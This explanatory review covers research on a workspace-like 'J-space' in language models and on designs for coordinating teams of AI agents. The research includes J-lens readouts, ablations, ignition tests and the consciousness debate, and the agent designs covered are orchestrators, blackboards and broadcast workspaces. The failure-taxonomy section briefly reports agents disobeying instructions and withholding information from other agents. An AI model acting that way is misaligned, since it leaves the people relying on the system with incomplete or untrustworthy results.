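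A list of words also does not show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct belief, a question or a claim that the model has rejected. Some readouts make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. They also cannot reliably predict whether a model will use the J-space for a new task.

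Averaging over many passages adds errors, since a direction that is right on average can be slightly wrong for a particular sentence. Nanda expects these errors to matter more for swaps and ablations than for reading, because an intervention adds or removes the inaccurate part of a vector along with the useful part.

Independent tests have had mixed results. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team found a weak positive effect in the reporting test and had moderate success with control. A comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the forum version of Nanda's commentary, describes using the J-lens on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model followed hints without saying so. The J-lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. This lead was smaller than the commenter had required in advance.

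*J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models, so they cannot say whether a small model has a weaker J-space or none.

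## Where language models match the workspace theory and where they do not

The J-space does much of what global workspace theory expects of a workspace, but the theory also requires a particular structure. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) reported a common observation that standard language models do not seem to have a workspace. Anthropic's findings reopened the question, and the company invited outside experts to comment on them. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long (2026) set out the theory's conditions in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*. A system needs parallel modules and a workspace that broadcasts to all of them. The workspace must be small enough to create a bottleneck, and what enters it next must depend on what it already holds. The neuronal version of the theory adds ignition and feedback loops.

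### A band of middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and found workspace-like content between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the model. Before that band, hardly any words stand out in the J-lens scores. Within it, a few words score far above the rest, and the top word tends to persist from one token to the next, as a topic or a goal would. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the token the model is about to produce.

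The boundaries may be less sharp than they look. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that testing only 25 layers exaggerates their sharpness. When Nanda and two colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, the middle zone looked more like two or three overlapping bands. All these measurements also depend on the J-lens, which may fail to read the early layers.

### From a blend to a choice

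An experiment with blended country names gave evidence for the 38 percent boundary that does not depend on the J-lens. It also tested for ignition. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings *e*, or initial vectors, of two country names, A and B:

blended input = (1 − α) × e_B + α × e_A

At each layer, they measured where the resulting state *h* lay on the line between the states that the two unmixed names produce:

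share of A = ((h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B)) / ((h_A − h_B) · (h_A − h_B))

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it roughly followed the mixture, so an input with 30 percent of A would give a share of about 0.3. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, the share stayed near 0 until the proportion of A reached a threshold, then jumped to nearly 1. The pattern held across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the model settled on one country for some prompts and on the other for others.

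Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that an early draft of the research did not establish all-or-none entry. They proposed showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast to see whether its J-space content switches on suddenly. The blending experiment partly answers them, but it tests a choice between two clear signals and not, as they proposed, whether a faint signal gets in at all. The sudden switch also appeared in the model's full state, most of which lies outside the J-space, though the J-space switched somewhat sooner. The model may just settle on a familiar word as it processes the input, without any contest for limited space.

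In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) looked for sudden transitions in 11 smaller models. Rahbar trained a simple classifier on each layer to extract information such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then measured how steeply accuracy rose from layer to layer. The average steepness was 130.0 in ordinary transformers and 68.7 in state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. For classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, it was 11.8.

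The difference fits the idea that attention helps spread information. However, ignition requires a threshold in the strength of the input, and a steep rise from layer to layer is not such a threshold. Rahbar also predicted that stronger inputs and larger models would produce steeper rises, but the results confirmed neither prediction.

### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated capacity by rebuilding the model's states from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next vector helped no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors, which together account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the states.

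The 25 active words may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because many of them can be related. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones ranked among the top 25 in the readout at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any one time across all the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer.

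When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the items. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour word.

Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. They suggest that the J-space may hold one overall "state of mind" at a time instead of dozens of separate contents. The model could keep two concepts active at once, but it had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind, much as a person might. Butlin and colleagues warn that the true capacity could be larger, because the J-lens misses concepts that have no token of their own.

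The J-space is small, but that alone does not make it a bottleneck. In the theory, specialists with no direct connection depend on the workspace to exchange information. In a transformer, the part of the state outside the J-space reaches the same later layers through the same residual stream. Attention can also retrieve information from earlier positions, so the model can still use a word that has dropped out of the J-space. The J-space therefore meets the theory's requirement of limited capacity much better than its requirement that information pass through the workspace.

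### Broadcast without a return path

Every later layer can read everything in the residual stream, so availability alone does not set the J-space apart. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model's parts respond to J-space content more strongly than to other content. They put one direction *v* at a time into the next layer's feed-forward network and measured the size of the output:

gain of v = size of output for v / median size of output for random directions

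The gain rose from about 1 in the early layers to about 10 in the workspace layers for J-lens vectors, but it stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that single neurons in the preceding layer write to.

To test broadcast between token positions, the researchers ranked the attention heads in the workspace layers by how strongly and faithfully they copied J-lens vectors, then switched off the top 1 percent. The rate at which the model successfully reported a concept inserted into its state fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off as many random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads.

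The tenfold gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Butlin and colleagues point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so one would expect those directions to have large effects inside the model too. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the method also favours signals that change slowly, and found in tests on open-weight models that J-lens directions grow more across layers and persist longer than random ones. Some of the gain, and some of the persistence that helped to locate the workspace band, may therefore come from how the lens selects directions.

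The experiment with attention heads is more convincing because removing the heads changed what the model could report. But it shows that certain heads carry a concept to where it is used, while the theory requires every specialist to receive it. Butlin and colleagues also note that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space.

In the brain, the workspace also sends signals back to the specialists that supplied its content. A transformer cannot do this within a forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces one token. By the time a concept such as "spider" appears in the middle layers, the early layers have finished processing that position and cannot use the concept.

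Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can reproduce what a loop does, for as many steps as there are layers. For longer reasoning, the model can write a token and read it back at the next step. This is a real loop but a narrow one, because the early layers receive only the chosen token, not the thousands of numbers used to choose it. Dehaene and Naccache accept that both mechanisms partly make up for the missing feedback, but they still see a major difference, because a brain stays active without input while a transformer only responds to it.

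Rahbar's results for Huginn, a language model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, leave open how much this repetition matters. Huginn's transitions were no steeper across depth (111.0) than those of ordinary transformers, but they were much steeper across repetitions (234.8).

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed adapting a test of whether people and animals can link two events across a gap in time. In the version for Claude, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words between them. Early results suggest that removing J-space content harms the model's predictions when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent. If these results hold, the J-space helps to link events across a delay, as the theory predicts a workspace should, even without a feedback loop to keep its content active.

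### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. They think there is strong evidence for the weakest, that some of a model's internal states are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these states form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream also connects modules as workspace theory describes.

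The difference between the first two claims matters because words could become reportable by unrelated routes. One mechanism might handle intermediate numbers in arithmetic while another handles planned rhymes, with little influence on each other. The J-lens would pick up both because both affect what the model says. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream in the limited capacity, the shared attention heads, and the way one step of reasoning shapes the next, but they are not yet convinced that one exists. The claim that a stream exists most needs evidence of the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues have not identified.

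Nanda argues for a "cognitive space" without relying on neuroscience. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only connection between layers. If many circuits produce or use the same concept, representing it in the same direction is efficient, just as programmers give shared functions a standard interface. Nanda considers the evidence for such a space overwhelming but is less sure of its detailed structure, and takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

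Nanda's team also found a possible case of J-space content guiding later processing. When Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout, sometimes just before words such as "song" or "poem". Pushing the model's state away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. However, removing them had little effect, and the team had chosen prompts in which the tokens were prominent. This is an early sign that the workspace can trigger a particular kind of processing, as a global workspace should.

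### Is it a modular system?

Gurnee and colleagues do not show that the processing outside the J-space consists of modules. Whether the whole model still counts as modular depends on whether one judges modularity more by what the parts do or by how separate they are.

One reason to call a language model modular is that some routines, such as breaking lines at the right width or continuing a text in Spanish, keep working when the J-space changes. These routines behave like specialists that do not need the workspace. When the model has to report the line length, however, the count appears in the J-space, much as a specialist's result would appear in a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache support the modular view, writing that a separation between modules and a workspace emerges during training.

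The case against a match is that nobody has identified the specialised parts or shown that they are isolated. A routine that does not use one word-related direction may still depend on hundreds of other signals. The circuits that track line length could share neurons and attention heads with many others. Butlin and colleagues think a language model may consist of many overlapping circuits that vary widely in how complex and connected they are. Without clear boundaries between modules, it is also hard to say what broadcasting to all of them would mean.

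The second answer is better supported for now. The evidence shows that many computations can use a common format, but not that those computations are otherwise separate. To establish that they are, researchers would have to find the components behind a routine such as counting characters, show that those components work without most of the model's other information, and show that their results reach other routines mainly through the J-space. Until then, arguments that depend on separable parts cannot use the J-space as an example.

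### Results from other models

*JLence*, an independent reproduction on four open-weight models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters each, confirmed several of the structural findings. All four models showed "Paris" in their middle layers when asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. The three zones also reappeared. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency together.

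The division between flexible reasoning and routine processing did not reappear. The project removed 40 J-space directions from the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and compared the damage with that from removing 40 random ones:

| Ability | Drop after removing J-space directions | Drop after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Routine abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

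If reasoning depended especially on the J-space, removing it should have harmed reasoning much more than removing random directions did. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also made this model continue the text in French, which did not happen in Claude. Even the swap from France to China was too broad, since it made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany. *JLence* attributes the failures to model size. The method may also be responsible, because the project removed a fixed set of directions from Gemma, while Gurnee and colleagues chose new ones at each token. However, a version of the test that chose new directions at each token also failed on the smaller Qwen models.

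*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that the theory does not easily explain. It split the state behind a decision in Llama-3.1-8B into its J-space component and the remainder. The model normally accepted in 46.7 percent of cases. Swapping the J-space component left the rate between 45.0 and 46.7 percent, while swapping the remainder reduced it to zero, the same as swapping the whole state. The readout at that point contained words such as "but" and "incorrectly", so the J-space held relevant-looking content that did not drive the decision. The result comes from one small model and one kind of decision, but weighing evidence is the sort of flexible task that the theory assigns to the workspace.

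The failed replication on GPT-2, *J-Lens*, is weaker evidence against the findings because it mainly scored the lens on predicting the model's next token. The J-lens is not meant for this, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it was also the worst of three methods at it in Claude. In GPT-2, the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next few tokens, where it should have had an advantage. But the replication did not test whether the J-lens could find a known unspoken step, such as "spider".

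A better lens might change some of these results. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the J-lens's signal comes from a small share of the position pairs it averages over, and proposes leaving out the rest, which it treats as noise.

### Models that process images

In November 2026, Huang and Wang extended the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The parts of these models have more distinct roles than those of text-only models. A vision encoder processes the image in small patches, and a language decoder combines the result with the question. The researchers built one lens for each part and expressed both readouts in the decoder's vocabulary. Given a photograph of a bicycle, a user can check whether "bicycle" ranks highly for a particular patch, and then in the decoder just before the answer.

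The method needed adapting for images because an image can produce far more tokens than a question does. In the decoder, the adapted version gives image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight in the average. It also subtracts the average state for ordinary photographs, because otherwise the same uninformative words ranked highest for many different images.

The question affected which concepts, such as the object or its colour, were readable in the decoder. Changing a concept inside the model could also redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning. In a controlled training run, concepts became readable early, but the model only later learned to reliably select the one a question called for. A common format therefore seems to develop separately from a way of choosing what to put in it. Huang and Wang found similar patterns in several model families, although the internal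 organisation differed.

The vision encoder is closer to a true module than anything researchers have identified in Claude, because it does one kind of work and has no access to the question. It also receives nothing back from the decoder. These models therefore have a recognisable specialist that contributes to a shared representation but receives no broadcast from it.

### What the findings imply about consciousness

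*J-Space* notes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness (information being available for reasoning, report and the control of action) from phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience itself). The J-space is evidence of something like access consciousness, but people disagree about what this implies for phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter a workspace. They think Claude has many of the ingredients, but they stress that it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) also interprets workspace theory as covering both kinds of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the inner workings of language models. However,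 they raise their estimate of phenomenal consciousness only modestly, because it may also require living cells or a body to regulate. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space content made Claude describe both its own experience and that of imagined people in flat, mechanical language, so the result shows how Claude writes about experience, not whether it has any.

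## Coordinating several AI agents through a manager or a shared record

The specialists in a modular system can also be whole AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, in a loop until it finishes a task. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A task that involves more text requires compressing the text or dividing the work. Several agents can each read a manageable share, but they then depend on messages for everything they have not read.

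Agents that work together are often copies of one model or of two similar models, so they differ little in skill. They count as modules mainly because each has its own instructions, has read different text and exchanges little with the others. Who decides what each agent sees therefore matters a lot. In the most common design, a manager decides. Other designs let the agents decide for themselves or broadcast the same selected content to all of them.

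### A manager that hands out tasks

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the pieces to other agents and merges their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one, called the lead agent, that answers research questions. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and writes each one an assignment. The subagents search in parallel and send back their findings. Once all have finished, the lead agent merges the findings and decides whether to create more subagents. When it has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

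The lead agent therefore controls what it tells each subagent, and each subagent determines how much of what it reads to report back. The subagents cannot coordinate with one another, and the lead agent cannot redirect them while they work.

OpenAI offers developers a similar feature that runs up to six subagents at once by default. In its documentation, the company recommends using subagents for independent tasks, such as reviewing separate documents, and keeping short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent.

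### Following one question through the system

In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent sometimes gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". This was too vague to show how the work should be divided, so one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic now has the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the chip question, the lead agent might tell one subagent to use company filings to find out why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, and to leave the current situation to the others.

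Suppose this subagent reads twenty pages and reports in three paragraphs that carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic and then lost their place in the queue. The lead agent receives that conclusion without the pages the subagent rejected or a passage that pointed to another cause, unless the subagent mentioned them. If another subagent reports a different cause, the lead agent has to choose between two summaries without the evidence behind either. Summaries can also leave out the quality of the sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, to more authoritative sources such as academic papers. A lead agent that reads only summaries may be unable to detect this.

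Anthropic compares this loss to a "game of telephone" and partly addresses it by letting subagents save their full output as files and send the lead agent only a reference. This preserves the detail, but the lead agent must use its own context window to read it, which dividing the work was meant to avoid.

### A record that every agent can read

Shared files are a simple form of blackboard, the design that Hearsay-II used to recognise speech. On a full blackboard, agents would handle the chip question without a manager. The user's question goes on the blackboard. One agent reads it and adds an entry on the cancelled orders of 2020. A second agent reads that entry and adds figures from a chipmaker's accounts that contradict it, and a third looks for evidence to settle the disagreement. The work ends when a stopping rule is met or an agent declares the question answered.

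With a shared record, each agent decides what to read, within the permissions the designer has set. Agents can read one another's work directly instead of relying on summaries, so less information is lost. But an agent can miss an entry it needs, and a long record will eventually exceed every agent's context window. Agents can also interfere with one another's work. OpenAI gives a main agent and its subagents the same file system, and warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

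*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) argues that a blackboard is passive because agents have to keep checking it and nothing prompts them to start or interrupt a task. This criticism fits a folder of shared files, but it applies less to the original design, Hearsay-II, in which a new entry triggered the programs that could use it.

### A workspace that broadcasts one thought

Shang's alternative is based on global workspace theory and runs in repeated cycles. At the start of each cycle, an "attention" agent reads the current conversation and names up to three things worth recalling, which the system retrieves from long-term memory. A "generator" agent then writes several candidate thoughts. A "critic" agent scores each one from −5 to +5 and adds a short comment. A "meta" agent picks one thought and decides whether the system should reply or keep thinking. The system adds the chosen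 thought to the short-term memory that the agents read in the next cycle. If the meta agent decided to reply, another agent puts the thought into words for the user.

The attention agent decides which old material all the agents see, and the meta agent decides which new thought they see. For the chip question, the candidates might be cancelled orders, a factory fire and a surge in demand for home electronics. If the meta agent picks cancelled orders, the system does not add the other two to its shared memory, and the generator would have to propose them again.

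Language-model agents that talk to each other for a long time tend to repeat themselves and agree. To counter this, Shang raises the generator's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, when its thinking seems stuck:

temperature = base temperature + α × e^(−β × H)

The system groups thoughts into clusters by meaning, and *H* measures how evenly the latest thought is spread over the clusters. With a base of 0.7, α of 0.5 and β of 2, the temperature rises from about 0.77 when *H* is 1 to 1.2 when *H* is 0. Shang interprets a low *H* as a sign of repetition. As written, however, the formula compares only the latest thought with the clusters, so a new thought that clearly fits one cluster would also have a low *H*, even if the previous thoughts were about something else.

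The design also departs from the theory it is based on. In Baars's account, specialists compete for the workspace and none of them is in charge. In Shang's design, one agent writes all the competing thoughts and another makes the final decision. Shang describes agents that act on their own when a broadcast concerns them, but the published algorithm calls them in a fixed order. Shang reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that such a system does better than an orchestrator or a single agent.

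### Where several agents beat one

Orchestrators have had much more testing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One kind of team had an orchestrator, another had agents debate as equals, and a hybrid combined the two. In the fourth, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs. Kim and colleagues did not test a blackboard, which they consider hard to apply directly to language models because classic blackboards use structured messages instead of ordinary language.

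Every design had the same tools and instructions, and the researchers set equal limits on total reasoning. These are the average success rates for three of the designs:

| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Agents that never communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
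| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Debating agents scored slightly better than a single agent on web searches (35 percent) and office tasks (66 percent). Across all tasks and teams, using several agents changed performance by an average of −0.3 percent, because large gains and losses almost cancelled out.

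The researchers' records of individual runs show why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. To assess a merger, one subagent studied news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same material in sequence and studied none of it in depth. Crafting a wall in Minecraft is a three-step job, and a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, and it used up its budget on messages about the job.

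Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The results in the table fit this only roughly. Debate helped with office tasks, where a single agent was already well above that level, and an orchestrator made results worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent was below it. The statistical evidence also weakened under stricter checks, which left only suggestive evidence that extra agents help less on tasks that are easy for one agent. The result that held up best was that such tasks tend to be easy for teams too. Kim and colleagues were more successful at predicting which design would do best, choosing correctly in 87 percent of held-out cases.

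Teams also needed more turns of reasoning. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, compared with 27.7 for a team with an orchestrator and 44.3 for the hybrid. The orchestrator team had almost the same overall success rate as the single agent but only about a third as many successes per token, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the equal budgets unless they left out some of the text the agents exchanged.

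Even when teams were useful, adding more agents did not always improve performance. With one older Google model, performance improved up to seven agents and then declined. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies attribute such limits to redundant output, too little diversity among the agents and growing coordination overhead.

### Giving one agent the same budget

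Anthropic reports a much larger advantage for its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 leads subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while a single agent that searched one company after another failed to do so.

Much of this gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem.

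Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. They begin with a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

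I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An ideal reader of the full text can do at least as well as the team, because it could write the team's messages itself and then proceed as the team would.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads and that the team has no other source of information. Anthropic's subagents break the second assumption because together they read more pages than would fit in one agent's context. Tran and Kiela test only questions that need no tools, where the argument applies best.

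They tested four models from 2025 on questions that require several linked facts. The teams included a sequential one, in which each agent solved a step and passed the result on, and a debate, in which two agents answered and then criticised each other. Accuracy averaged over the models and two sets of questions was:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
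| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The lowest token limit was too small for useful reasoning in any design. At 1,000 tokens the single agent scored clearly higher on average, but at 10,000 debate did almost as well. At the highest limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored 45.8 percent with debate and 42.8 percent alone on the harder set of questions. Tran and Kiela consider gaps of this kind too small to be statistically reliable. Their results are good evidence against passing a chain of reasoning from agent to agent, but weaker evidence against having agents check one another.

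Equal token limits also did not quite lead to equal token use. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash used only about 200 to 290 when it worked alone, and about twice as many when it worked as a sequential team. The single agent still answered more questions correctly, 389 out of 1,175 compared with the team's 337.

Some of the team's mistakes came from the handover. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of the 72 cases where only the team was right. More often, the team explored about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent and drifted from the question.

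Tran and Kiela also tested the agents on damaged text. When they replaced 70 percent of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the nonsense. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead. A long or cluttered context is therefore not enough on its own to justify a team.

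These results are compatible with the large gain that Kim and colleagues found on financial analysis under limits that were meant to be equal. In that task the agents had to find their information, and the search split naturally into separate parts. When one agent already has all the information, dividing the reasoning mostly adds opportunities to lose some of that information.

### How teams of agents fail

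Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven popular systems for running teams of agents. Six experts read records of the agents' work on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the full collection contains 1,642 records, which a language model labelled. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks.

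Many of these failures are not about coordination, since an agent working alone could also disobey its instructions or stop too early. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the categories to its own agents, reports a rate of 32.3 percent for misalignment between agents. But that category includes drifting off the task (7.4 percent) and going ahead without clearing up an ambiguity (6.8 percent), which single agents also do. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, which plainly require a second agent, total only 2.7 percent.

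Kim and colleagues used a narrower definition of coordination failure: misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents with inconsistent pictures of the situation. The rate was 1.8 percent with an orchestrator, 3.2 percent with debate and 12.4 percent in the hybrid, which had the most complicated communication rules. It was zero among agents that never communicated, although these had the lowest overall success rate. Counts like this leave out messages that agents should have sent but didn't.

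An orchestrator can also catch mistakes when it merges results, because comparing several summaries can reveal some of what each one leaves out. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents omitted a fact or relationship they had already established. The rate was 24.1 percent among agents that never communicated and 8.3 percent among agents with an orchestrator.

Communication can also cause errors when every message arrives intact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In one, agents that criticised each other's answers talked a minority out of a correct view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, agents trying to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint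 of their estimates. Gong and colleagues similarly found that a model often adopts another's wrong answer even when it could have answered correctly alone.

Meiklejohn reports that Cemri and colleagues improved performance by 15.6 percent when they added a check of the result against the task's overall goal. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their prediction that better models alone "will be insufficient" to remove all the failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. The comparison with human organisations is plausible, but they could study only the models of early 2025, and several of the failures on their list, such as disobeying instructions, should become less common with better models.

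All these percentages depend on correctly identifying the cause of each failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that language models asked to find the cause can disagree even when given the same information.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used far larger teams to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest, pushed only by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also gives the figure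 of 10,000 and adds that the agents ran on a model the public cannot use.

OpenAI divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could send messages only within their own group, and they could run code and search a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point.

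The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with other groups. The group that found the proof received such guidance. At this level the system combined features of an orchestrator and a workspace, because people assigned the problems and decided when to share results, while Codex condensed what each group had learned for the others.

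Less is known about coordination inside the groups. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether a group had managers or a shared record, who divided up the work, or how agents settled disagreements. While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they must have worked for long stretches between messages. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a direct message.

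The run shows that a very large team can produce a result of the highest difficulty, but OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller team or with one agent that had the same number of tokens. The clearest advantage was speed. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did work that would take a single agent about 100 years. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Kim and colleagues warned that each agent's share of the reasoning becomes too small beyond three or four agents, but they assumed a fixed budget, which OpenAI did not need to keep to.

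Mathematics also suits large teams because a computer can check the finished result. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and confirming it. Thousands of agents could therefore pursue mistaken ideas without putting the final answer at risk. A team investigating a chip shortage has no such check, so an error in one subagent's summary can end up in the final report.

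## Does modular design make AI more capable?

Modular design could make AI more capable by saving computation, by helping a system generalise to new situations, or by making it easier to add new abilities. The evidence is by far the strongest for saving computation, and it comes from mixture-of-experts models, but that saving does not depend on the experts combining distinct skills. People who hope modularity will make AI as flexible as a human mind are usually thinking of generalisation, where the evidence is much more mixed.

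### The argument from reusable parts

The argument that modules improve generalisation has four steps:

1. Many tasks are made of parts that recur in other tasks.
2. Separate modules can each learn one of these parts.
3. A narrow shared channel pushes the modules into a common format, so that each can use what the others send.
4. The system can therefore handle new combinations of familiar parts, and it needs less data because it does not have to see every combination.

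Ten animals, ten colours and ten actions are only 30 parts, but they combine into 1,000 possible scenes. A system that learned each part separately could in principle handle all 1,000 scenes after seeing a few dozen. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills quickly from little experience. It argues that the functions described by global workspace theory support this ability in people and could do the same in machines.

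### The consciousness prior

The best-known reason to expect a narrow channel to help comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) proposes a prior, which is a built-in preference that steers learning towards some solutions over others. This prior favours representations in which a few variables at a time are enough to say something true or useful about the world. "Consciousness" here means only the information that a system currently attends to.

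The design has two levels. One network turns each observation *s* into a large state *h*, which summarises everything the system currently knows. A second network uses attention to select a few elements of that state, and these form a "thought" *c*:

full state: hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

thought: cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The random input *z* varies the selection, so the system explores different thoughts. A third network checks whether an earlier thought fits what happened later, and training adjusts the full state to make its thoughts more accurate. In Bengio's example of a pile of blocks on a table, nobody can predict exactly where each block will land, but it may be easy to predict whether the pile will fall off. A system that had to predict every pixel would put most of its effort into details it cannot get right.

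*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, a 2020 follow-up, states the assumption more exactly. It treats knowledge as a set of constraints that each link only a few high-level variables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ product over all constraints j of fⱼ(the few variables in constraint j)

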